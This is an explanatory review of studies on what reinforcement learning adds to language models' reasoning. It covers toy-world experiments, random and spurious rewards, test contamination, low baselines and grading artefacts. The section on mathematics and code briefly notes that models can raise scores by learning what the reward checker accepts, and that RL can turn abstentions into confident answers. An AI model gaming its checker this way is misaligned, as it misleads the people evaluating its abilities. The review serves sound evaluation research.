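DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 than is usual. It gave the number of fine-tuning examples by subject (395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in programming, for instance), the settings for each stage and the computing time. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the fine-tuning data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000. OLMo-3's developers released the checkpoints as well. Other developers disclosed less. Qwen's report on Qwen3 mentions a pre-training stage with more reasoning and synthetic data but, as Kou and colleagues point out, doesn't make clear whether that data included reasoning traces. Qwen3.8-27B was released without a base version, so outsiders can't measure what its later training added. The same is true of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

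More disclosure would help in assigning credit to training methods, but it wouldn't give each method a fixed share, as Kou and colleagues' MATH-500 scores for two models with open checkpoints show. In these results, OLMo-3's fine-tuning includes preference tuning.

| Base model | No further training | RL only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 52.3 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
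| MiMo-7B | 65.8 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

RL added 10.6 points when applied to MiMo's base model but only 2.0 when applied after fine-tuning. For OLMo-3, the gains were 32.6 and 1.0 points. How useful RL looks on this test therefore depends heavily on which of the two gains a developer reports.

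## Models trained from scratch under controlled conditions

A skill that appears after RL may already have been in the model, and with most models nobody can check. Even OLMo-3's published training data is too large for anyone to find every passage that might have taught a particular skill. Some researchers therefore invent a small world with its own rules, write all the training data themselves, train a model only on that data, and then apply RL. They know exactly which skills the data contained, and they can test what the model could do before RL. Other groups start from a released model and teach it invented functions or symbols, which gives them control over only part of what it knows.

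### Arithmetic just beyond the training range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated word problems. Their generator creates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if a program verified every step as well as the result, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate pass@k.

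They then ran GRPO on problems from several ranges of difficulty. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model had practised. But when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it had occasionally solved before RL, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percent. Practice on problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't produce such gains.

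Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", where the model succeeds often enough for GRPO to reinforce its successes. They think this explains the dispute over pass@k, because Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming that pre-training already covered well, while studies that found large gains used unfamiliar tasks.

That is plausible, but the flat result inside the training range is weaker evidence than it looks, because pass@128 was already close to its maximum there and had little room to rise. The gains outside the range may also come largely from doing each operation more reliably, an improvement that compounds over a long problem. A 20-operation problem in this world takes more of the same arithmetic than a 10-operation one, though the model also has to keep track of a larger network.

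Another experiment varied how much pre-training data covered a second kind of story. Pre-training included the first kind at all difficulties up to 20 operations, but the second only in problems with two operations. RL then used both kinds equally, at every difficulty. RL failed to teach the second kind when it made up none of the pre-training data or 0.1 percent of it. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of the second kind, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 percent. With RL, the model could evidently combine a little knowledge of the new stories with long calculations learned from the old ones. But 1 percent of the 10 billion pre-training tokens is 100 million tokens, so the model had already seen many examples of the second kind.

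The best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, which is ordinary next-token training, depended on how many operations the problems required. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training on such problems followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little mid-training and a lot of RL worked best, and combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 percent. Rewarding valid steps as well as right answers added 4 to 5 percent to pass@1 on these longest problems.

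### Compressed steps in an invented language

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a setting in which a program can classify every step a model writes. It has 20 letters. Each letter stands for one to three strings of other letters, and no two letters share a string. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and replacing the string with its letter is a contraction. They pre-trained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, the model had to contract a word to a single letter. It earned a reward if its steps had the right format and its last letter was correct, even if some steps broke the rules.

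Suppose that c stands for ae, and a stands for bc. The word bae then takes two contractions:

> bae → bc → a

After RL, the model could write this instead:

> bae → a

This compressed step, or macro, is valid because it has the same effect as two permitted steps, but the pre-training data contained only single steps. The model also learned to contract separate parts of a word at once. For example, if b stands for dff as well, dffae can become bc in one step. The program counted any other new kind of step as invalid.

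Compression helped because the model could write only 256 tokens. The test problems came in five groups of 16. Solutions written one step at a time fit within the limit in the easiest group, and need one more step in each harder group than in the last. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pre-trained model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 problems, from the easiest group to the hardest. It failed all 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest groups, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.02 percent. After RL, it could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

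For thousands of updates, the model mainly got better at single contractions. Compressed steps began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and overtook single ones at around 12,500. By the end of training, most compressed steps repeated macros that the model had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of methods and wasn't finding a new one by chance each time.

Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first and then levelled off. It produced plenty of new kinds of step, but a large share of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by what each method does with failures. For any kind of step, GRPO's push has the same sign as

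> share of right attempts that contain the step − share of wrong attempts that contain it

In a group of two right and two wrong attempts, an invalid step might appear in one right attempt and both wrong ones. The fraction of right attempts containing the step minus the fraction of wrong attempts containing it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong attempts and trains the model to imitate the right ones, including the invalid step.

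The incentive to take such steps depends on what the model could see, which the paper reports inconsistently. According to the main text, the model saw only the word, but according to the appendix, it also saw the target letter. If the target was visible, an invalid jump straight to it would have earned the full reward.

The pre-training data strongly affected whether RL produced compressed steps. The researchers varied how often contractions followed one another in that data. When contractions rarely came in chains, RL never reliably produced compressed steps. A control model was pre-trained on about as many contractions as a model that learned to compress, but with fewer in a row, and it did little better than the model with the fewest contractions. RL seems to have needed examples of one contraction leading to another before it could merge them.

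This is probably the clearest case of RL producing a procedure that the training data didn't contain. The scores alone would be less convincing, because the hard problems were hard due to the token limit. With a higher limit, the pre-trained model might have solved many of them one step at a time. The audit is stronger evidence because it shows that the new steps were valid and that the model kept using them. It is debatable how new the steps are, since each gives the same result as steps the model already knew.

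### The same test with Boolean circuits

The letters are arbitrary, so the small model might simply have memorised which strings earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, using circuits made of logic gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the following circuit, gate 1 compares B with itself:

> gate 1 = B XOR B
>
> gate 2 = A XOR gate 1

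The researchers gave the gates meaningless names and taught the model their behaviour through fine-tuning that included only single-gate steps. They set a limit of 128 tokens, so the harder circuits again required compression. To simplify A XOR (B XOR B) one gate at a time, the model first finds that gate 1, B XOR B, is always 0, and then that gate 2 equals A. A macro reduces the whole expression to A in a single step.

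Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved a longer one even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, within 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions used a valid macro. The audit also recorded which macros the model applied correctly, with X and Y standing for any part of a circuit.

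| Macro | Needed during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model can't have memorised strings. It also generalised to a macro it had never needed, which likewise removes a part with a constant value. The last macro in the table uses a different principle, and the model never found it.

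Qwen3-4B had a large and unknown training set, however, which must have included Boolean algebra. Once fine-tuning showed how the gates behave, the model may have recognised them and used simplifications it already knew. The circuit results show that the effect isn't limited to tiny models, but only the results from the invented language support the claim that the compressed steps were absent from the training data.

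### Chess: better moves and worse ones

Chess is much richer than the 20 letters, but a program can still judge every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, with a reward only when every move of the solution was right.

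For each position, the researchers estimated the probability of the correct move before and after RL. They found three main kinds of change.

| Change | Correct move before RL | After RL | More common on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Among the top three | More probable | Easy puzzles |
| Tail discovery | Probability below 5 percent | Among the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Outside the top three | Still outside, with the favourite wrong move more probable | Hard puzzles |

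RL thus did what both sides of the dispute describe, and on hard puzzles it also entrenched some mistakes further. Shen and colleagues tested the sharpening view with the power formula that Karan and Du used for sampling. If RL only raised every probability to the same power, plotting the log probabilities after RL against those before it would give a straight line with the same slope in every position. The overall slope rose during training, so RL sharpened the model on average. But the line fitted only moderately well, and the slopes varied substantially between positions.

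In the cases described as "tail discovery", the correct move was unlikely but not necessarily out of the model's reach. A move with a probability just under 5 percent has about a 56 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL in all but the smallest of the four models examined, which had 20 million parameters. Gains on some hard puzzles and entrenched mistakes on others would produce that result.

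The many combinations of model size, pre-training and RL also made it possible to predict RL's results from the model it started with. Over the range they tested, pass@1 roughly followed

> score = f(pre-training loss) + g(model size, pre-training tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Models with lower loss, meaning they better predicted moves in human games they hadn't seen, tended to score higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the amount of RL increased. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models with more pre-training data. When total compute was small, it was best to put nearly all of it into pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL grew from 5 to 32 percent as total compute increased.

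A model with better pre-training produces more correct answers for RL to reinforce, so it would learn faster from RL even if everything RL taught it were new. Its faster learning therefore doesn't show that RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Compressing two known steps is one way to build on existing skills, and applying them in new combinations is another. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper that appeared at ICLR in 2026, tested whether RL can teach this. They invented 25 functions that transform strings of text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts each character in angled quotation marks:

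> func_16(aab) = ab
>
> func_15(func_16(aab)) = «a»«b»

The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the individual functions. The model saw the function definitions only while writing example solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on those solutions without the definitions, so it had to learn what each function name meant. Next, they used GRPO to train it on nested pairs of functions, rewarding it when the final string was correct. The test problems used functions absent from the RL problems.

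RL on pairs of nested functions raised accuracy from about 5 to 30 percent on three nested functions and from about 1 to 15 percent on four. After RL on single functions, the model scored about 90 percent on single functions but stayed near zero on three or more nested functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never exceeded 2.6 percent on three functions. On five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. If the gain came from sharpening, the lead should shrink as attempts increase.

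The skill also helped with the number game Countdown. RL on nested string functions raised the score on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent, without any RL on Countdown. This worked only if fine-tuning had already taught the model the basics of the game.

It is less certain whether composition was new to the model. Llama's training data must have included a great deal of program code with nested function calls, and Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to distinguish learning to compose from amplifying an existing skill. The starting model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, but its training on single functions could have caused this. Asking the original Llama for nested results, with the function definitions in its prompt, would help settle whether it could already compose.

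### Experiments in which RL did not teach composition

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their problems use arithmetic that wraps around after 10, with the numbers 0 to 10 written as arbitrary symbols. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. A composed problem chains several of these, with each answer used in the next.

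Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary problems and on composed problems with two parts. RL then clearly improved the model on composed problems with three to five parts. When they left the two-part problems out of fine-tuning, the same RL did not improve the model, although it could solve the separate parts. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's finding.

Their main experiment shows more clearly what RL failed to produce. The models could solve problems by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each method suits one of the two kinds of problem. The researchers taught some models one method and others both, using problems with 2 to 5 operations. The table gives the percentage of problems with 6 to 9 operations that the models then solved.

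| Methods taught | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

Before RL, the models that could use both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 RL updates, they learned to match the method to the problem. Models that could use only one method never learned the other. On problems that require finding the starting number, for instance, the forward-only models solved 10.7 percent before RL and 11.0 percent afterwards. As in Zhang's arithmetic world, harder practice problems worked better than familiar ones.

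RL did even less in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* by Ma and Anand (2026). Qwen3-8B was given three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and had to write a program in a language with 119 functions to perform it. After fine-tuning on one-function programs, the model solved none of 500 two-step tasks in 512 attempts at each. After training with each of four versions of GRPO, its pass@64 on two-step tasks was still 1 percent or less.

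Including a hundred two-step examples in fine-tuning raised that figure to about 18 percent, but only when the examples couldn't be solved in one step. Mirroring a grid horizontally and vertically, for instance, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single function in this language. When the examples had shortcuts like this, the figure stayed below 1 percent. Applying GRPO to a model fine-tuned on the examples without shortcuts added 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but the gain had disappeared by 512 attempts. GRPO produced no detectable gain on programs with three or four steps.

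### What could explain the clash

| Study | What the model had learned before RL | RL problems | Effect of RL on composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Two nested functions | Large, including on deeper nests |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large |
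| Ma and Anand | One-step programs | One to five steps | None |
| Ma and Anand | One-step and some two-step programs | One to five steps | Small on two steps, none beyond |

The most likely explanation for the difference is how often each starting model succeeded on its RL problems. Yuan's model began RL with the shortest possible combinations. Rejection fine-tuning on these reached a 15 percent success rate, and at that rate a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 73 percent of the time. Krishnamurthy's model went straight from single problems to chains of three to five, where it probably had almost no successes to reinforce. The missing experiment is to run RL on two-part problems first and see whether the model still needs to be shown examples.

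Another difference between the tasks is that Yuan's problems name the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out, while in the grid task it has to find them. With 119 functions to choose from, there are 14,161 ordered pairs, before counting the choices of what each function applies to. Ma and Anand also turned off the model's written reasoning, though fine-tuning on worked reasoning didn't change their conclusion.

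Model size is a weaker explanation. Krishnamurthy's model was much smaller than Yuan's, but *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models from the same family with as few as 1.5 billion parameters learned new combinations. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, after removing every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C. The models still learned to use the pattern, first in three-number puzzles and then in four-number ones. Before RL, they could write such expressions but hardly ever did when a puzzle needed them. RL seems to have taught them when to use the pattern, much as it taught Krishnamurthy's models when to work backwards.

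Park and colleagues also found that the shape of a combination matters independently of its length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88 percent of the time when it wrote a four-number expression that divides one pair by another, but only 61 percent of the time for expressions like A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The second kind takes planning because the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the bracket. The gap was smaller at 7 billion parameters, with 91 percent right for the first kind and 80 percent for the second.

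The studies do agree that practising skills one at a time isn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of them. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

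RL on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences of them, while RL on sequences improved both. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. Models trained on single operations performed the separate steps almost perfectly, but their scores on the whole task fell to near zero as it grew. Sun and colleagues had seen the same failure in mathematics, although their models often scored above 69 percent on each skill they had practised. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training in that study gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

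### From toy worlds to large models

Some of these findings have held up outside the settings that produced them. Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and ran fine-tuning and RL from 14 checkpoints. Lower pre-training loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and models with more pre-training improved faster. However, the study covered only one training run at one model size. Nearly a third of its text also came from data used in OLMo-3's mid-training, which includes written reasoning, so the study can't show how well RL would work without such reasoning in the data.

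*Composition-RL* (2026) tested composition in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each training problem joins two mathematics problems so that the second requires a value from the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems made of three parts.

| Model size | RL on ordinary problems | RL including two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
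| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

This result points in the same direction as Yuan's, and it comes from realistic problems and models of a useful size. But the models could already solve many of the three-part problems without this training, and practice on joined problems may have taught them to handle an unusual format. So although the gains are good evidence that the models got better at long problems, they are weak evidence of a new ability.

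The numbers from toy worlds probably don't transfer to large models. One percent of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 150 billion tokens, and nobody thinks a large model needs that much text about every subject before RL can improve it there. A large model can draw on related subjects, whereas the 100-million-parameter models were trained only on arithmetic story problems. The "edge of competence" is also harder to locate in a large model, because counting operations measures difficulty well when every problem is of one kind, but no similar scale covers everything in a large model's training data.

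Results from small models could understate or overstate what RL does in larger ones. Small models have few skills to combine, which limits what RL can build. They also have few ready-made solutions, so RL may have to construct procedures that a larger model would recall. Frontier developers also train for much longer. Krishnamurthy's RL runs lasted at most 1,000 updates and took two to three hours, and in the invented language, compressed steps became common only after more than 10,000 updates. A short run that produces nothing new is therefore poor evidence about what frontier training can do.

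## Why mathematics and code make ability and training hard to separate

Apart from experiments in invented worlds, most evidence about RL comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. But a higher score in these fields can have several causes. The checker that gives rewards in training usually works much like the one that grades the test, so a model can score higher by learning what the checker accepts. Pre-training data also contain many worked solutions, some to problems that researchers use as tests. A mathematics answer is often a single number, short enough to memorise or, as the pass@k studies found, to reach by luck.

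| What may have improved | Control that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | New problems of similar difficulty, with a check on the steps as well as the answer |
| Formatting | A second grader that accepts the same answer in any form |
| Recall | Problems newer than the model, and a test of whether it can complete old ones from a fragment |
| Reliability of sampling | Many attempts, or a majority vote, from the starting model |
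| Choice of method | A prompt that makes the starting model use the trained model's method |
| Willingness to answer | A separate count of unanswered questions |

The last row comes from *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which warns that RL can turn abstentions into confident answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts, so a higher pass@1 on these tests can hardly show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

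### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500. The table gives its gain in percentage points.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
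| Wrong answer | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

A coin toss should teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give a rule for how much of the training signal survives a checker's random errors:

> remaining signal = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

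A coin toss accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, which leaves zero.

Most of these gains didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only with rewards that carried some information about the answer. The gains were also smaller on newer problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points to the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, none of the four substitute rewards added more than 4.5 points.

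Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python in its answers. Before RL, it did so in 65 percent of them, although it had no interpreter and had to predict the code's output itself. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right and 28.0 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6 percent. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any RL. The same sentence cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

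So random rewards may have helped Qwen by strengthening a habit that happened to suit it, but the habit can't be the only cause. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, format rewards stopped working. Rewards for correct answers still worked, and rewards for wrong answers helped on MATH-500 as much as before.

### How a coin toss could strengthen a habit

Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but clipping may keep the pushes from cancelling. Shao and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in 2025 and presented it as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026. Clipping limits how far GRPO can usefully move a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20 percent, upward pushes stop counting once the probability has risen by more than that, while downward pushes still count. But a token with a probability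 of 0.85 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so its upward pushes always count. On average, training therefore favours what the model was already likely to write.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a simple problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO shifted the model towards whichever action the model was initially more likely to choose, whereas REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

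Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That ratio is not decisive, because random changes largely cancel over many updates while a small steady bias adds up. The runs without clipping are better evidence, though Shao and colleagues found that accuracy in such runs could rise or fall by chance.

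Chen and colleagues also got gains from random rewards outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model distilled from R1 went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 updates, before training without clipping broke down. They suggest that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. But by their own formulas, the average push towards right answers is zero whatever the model's success rate, so their account can explain why training is steadier for strong models but not why the scores rise.

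### Did the models already know the questions?

Another explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen models' training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word and how often they gave the right answer.

| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced (%) | Right answer given (%) |
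|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general Qwen2.5-7B model supplied the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. The effect disappeared on LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen models. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20 percent of the 2024 AIME problems from a fragment but none of the 2025 ones.

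Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen, made of random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Because the answers had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, they gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards steadily raised the average score above the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis.

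There is very strong evidence that Qwen models had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that recall produced the gains. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new to the models, and a model may have no better method for it that training with random rewards could bring out. Shao and colleagues had also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by reciting stored answers.

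A replication, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows that random rewards can work without contamination. It used computer-generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

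To test whether two versions of a model gained different amounts because different answers were being rewarded, researchers trained both on the same stored answers with random rewards. The version from the end of pre-training gained 2.9 points on average, and the one from early in mid-training gained 13.7. The versions therefore responded differently to the same training. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent.

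The highest figures overstate the typical gain because they come from the best of many runs. With a different set of stored answers, the mid-training version rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about which answers are right, which random rewards don't provide.

Random rewards can bring out a method that suits the task, and on MATH-500 they may also bring out memorised answers. This affects much of the research on RL, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. The power-sampling results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 may also partly reflect better recall.

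### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single question. In one of the questions they tried, the wind's pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed:

> P = k × A × V³

At 8 miles an hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, so k is 1/256. The answer, the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet, is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles an hour.

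GRPO on copies of this problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by about 30 points or more, even though the answer key had a slight error, 12.8 instead of 12.7. The starting model already gave 12.7 in more than half of its attempts, so it had little to learn about solving the problem. Training on nearly any of the other problems tested also raised the score, except those on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. With one of the successful problems, the score went from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Test scores kept rising long after the model had learned to solve its one training problem. Eventually its answers to that problem became a multilingual jumble with the calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions stayed readable and mostly right.

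One problem about sails can't teach algebra, geometry and number theory, so the model must have had nearly all of this ability beforehand. Wang and colleagues say that most of the gain from some training problems, and much of the gain from the full set, may come from fixing the format of the answers. The choice of method also matters. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the sentence about Python raised the same model's score from 36.2 to 60.4 percent without any training. That is about two-thirds of the 37.6 points the model gained when RL on one problem took it to 73.6 percent.

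### Baselines measured too low

If researchers underestimate the starting model, they credit RL with ability the model already had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers, including the ones on random rewards and on a single problem, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had significantly under-reported the starting model's score. In quite a few, the RL-trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Some of the official scores used worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't always even. But worked examples require no training, and Chandak and colleagues argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat them.

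A small change in the prompt can distort a baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the base models' scores, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without that format. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless Latin filler to the prompt could raise that model's score significantly.

Grading can also distort the comparison. The program that finds the answer in a model's text may look only inside an answer box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its RL-trained counterpart put B in a box. Both were right, but a grader that reads only boxes marked only the boxed answer correct. Over 500 such questions, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with that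 grader and 9.8 points with one that accepted the answer in either place.

### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Several studies have trained models on mathematics, found higher scores on general multiple-choice tests, and concluded that the reasoning transferred. Lyu re-graded the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three such tests. Each pair consisted of a base model and its RL-trained counterpart. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual graders and 4.0 with the more flexible one. Formatting therefore accounted for 82 percent of the reported gain, or 77 percent when language models graded the answers instead.

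Most of the gain in Du and colleagues' short RL run was in presentation, but that isn't true of every model and test. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Formatting also didn't explain the gains on MATH-500 and GSM8K with graders that read the boxed answer, because the base models already boxed nearly all the answers they stated.

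The remaining evidence suggests modest transfer that depends on the training set. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 48.0 percent on ARC-Easy, a school science test. It scored 51.6 percent after RL on 7,500 mathematics problems, 55.8 percent after RL on one problem, and 42.2 percent after RL on the set of 1,209 problems. The best result came from training on a single problem, which is hard to explain as new reasoning skill. Earlier results also suggest narrow gains. Wen and colleagues saw no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions, and a Phi model became worse at programming after RL on mathematics alone.

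Training in the field itself can help much more, but it has the same measurement problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would work better.

| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, answering directly | 2.7 |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 63.4 |
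| RL | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning, then RL | 61.8 or 67.5, depending on the RL algorithm |

Random guessing between two ideas would be right about half the time, so the starting model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. The real improvement is probably closer to 15 points than to 45. Training the model to imitate answers without reasoning produced most of the improvement, so even a large gain from RL in a new field needn't come from better reasoning.

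### Where written steps help

The benefit of written steps also varies by task, and comparisons between different models can mislead. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found no effect on emotional support in 11 comparisons of the same models with thinking switched on and off. Reasoning models had scored about 2 points below ordinary chat models on this task, but the paper withdrew the claim that their training caused the gap.

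The same caution applies to a test of Japanese riddles in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025). Reasoning models solved 19.25 percent of the riddles, and other models solved 9.42 percent. Newer models also did better, and most reasoning models are fairly new. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models coped better with altered questions about other people's beliefs. As the paper acknowledges, it didn't compare reasoning models with base models given other kinds of help, and Claude with thinking off is not a base model.

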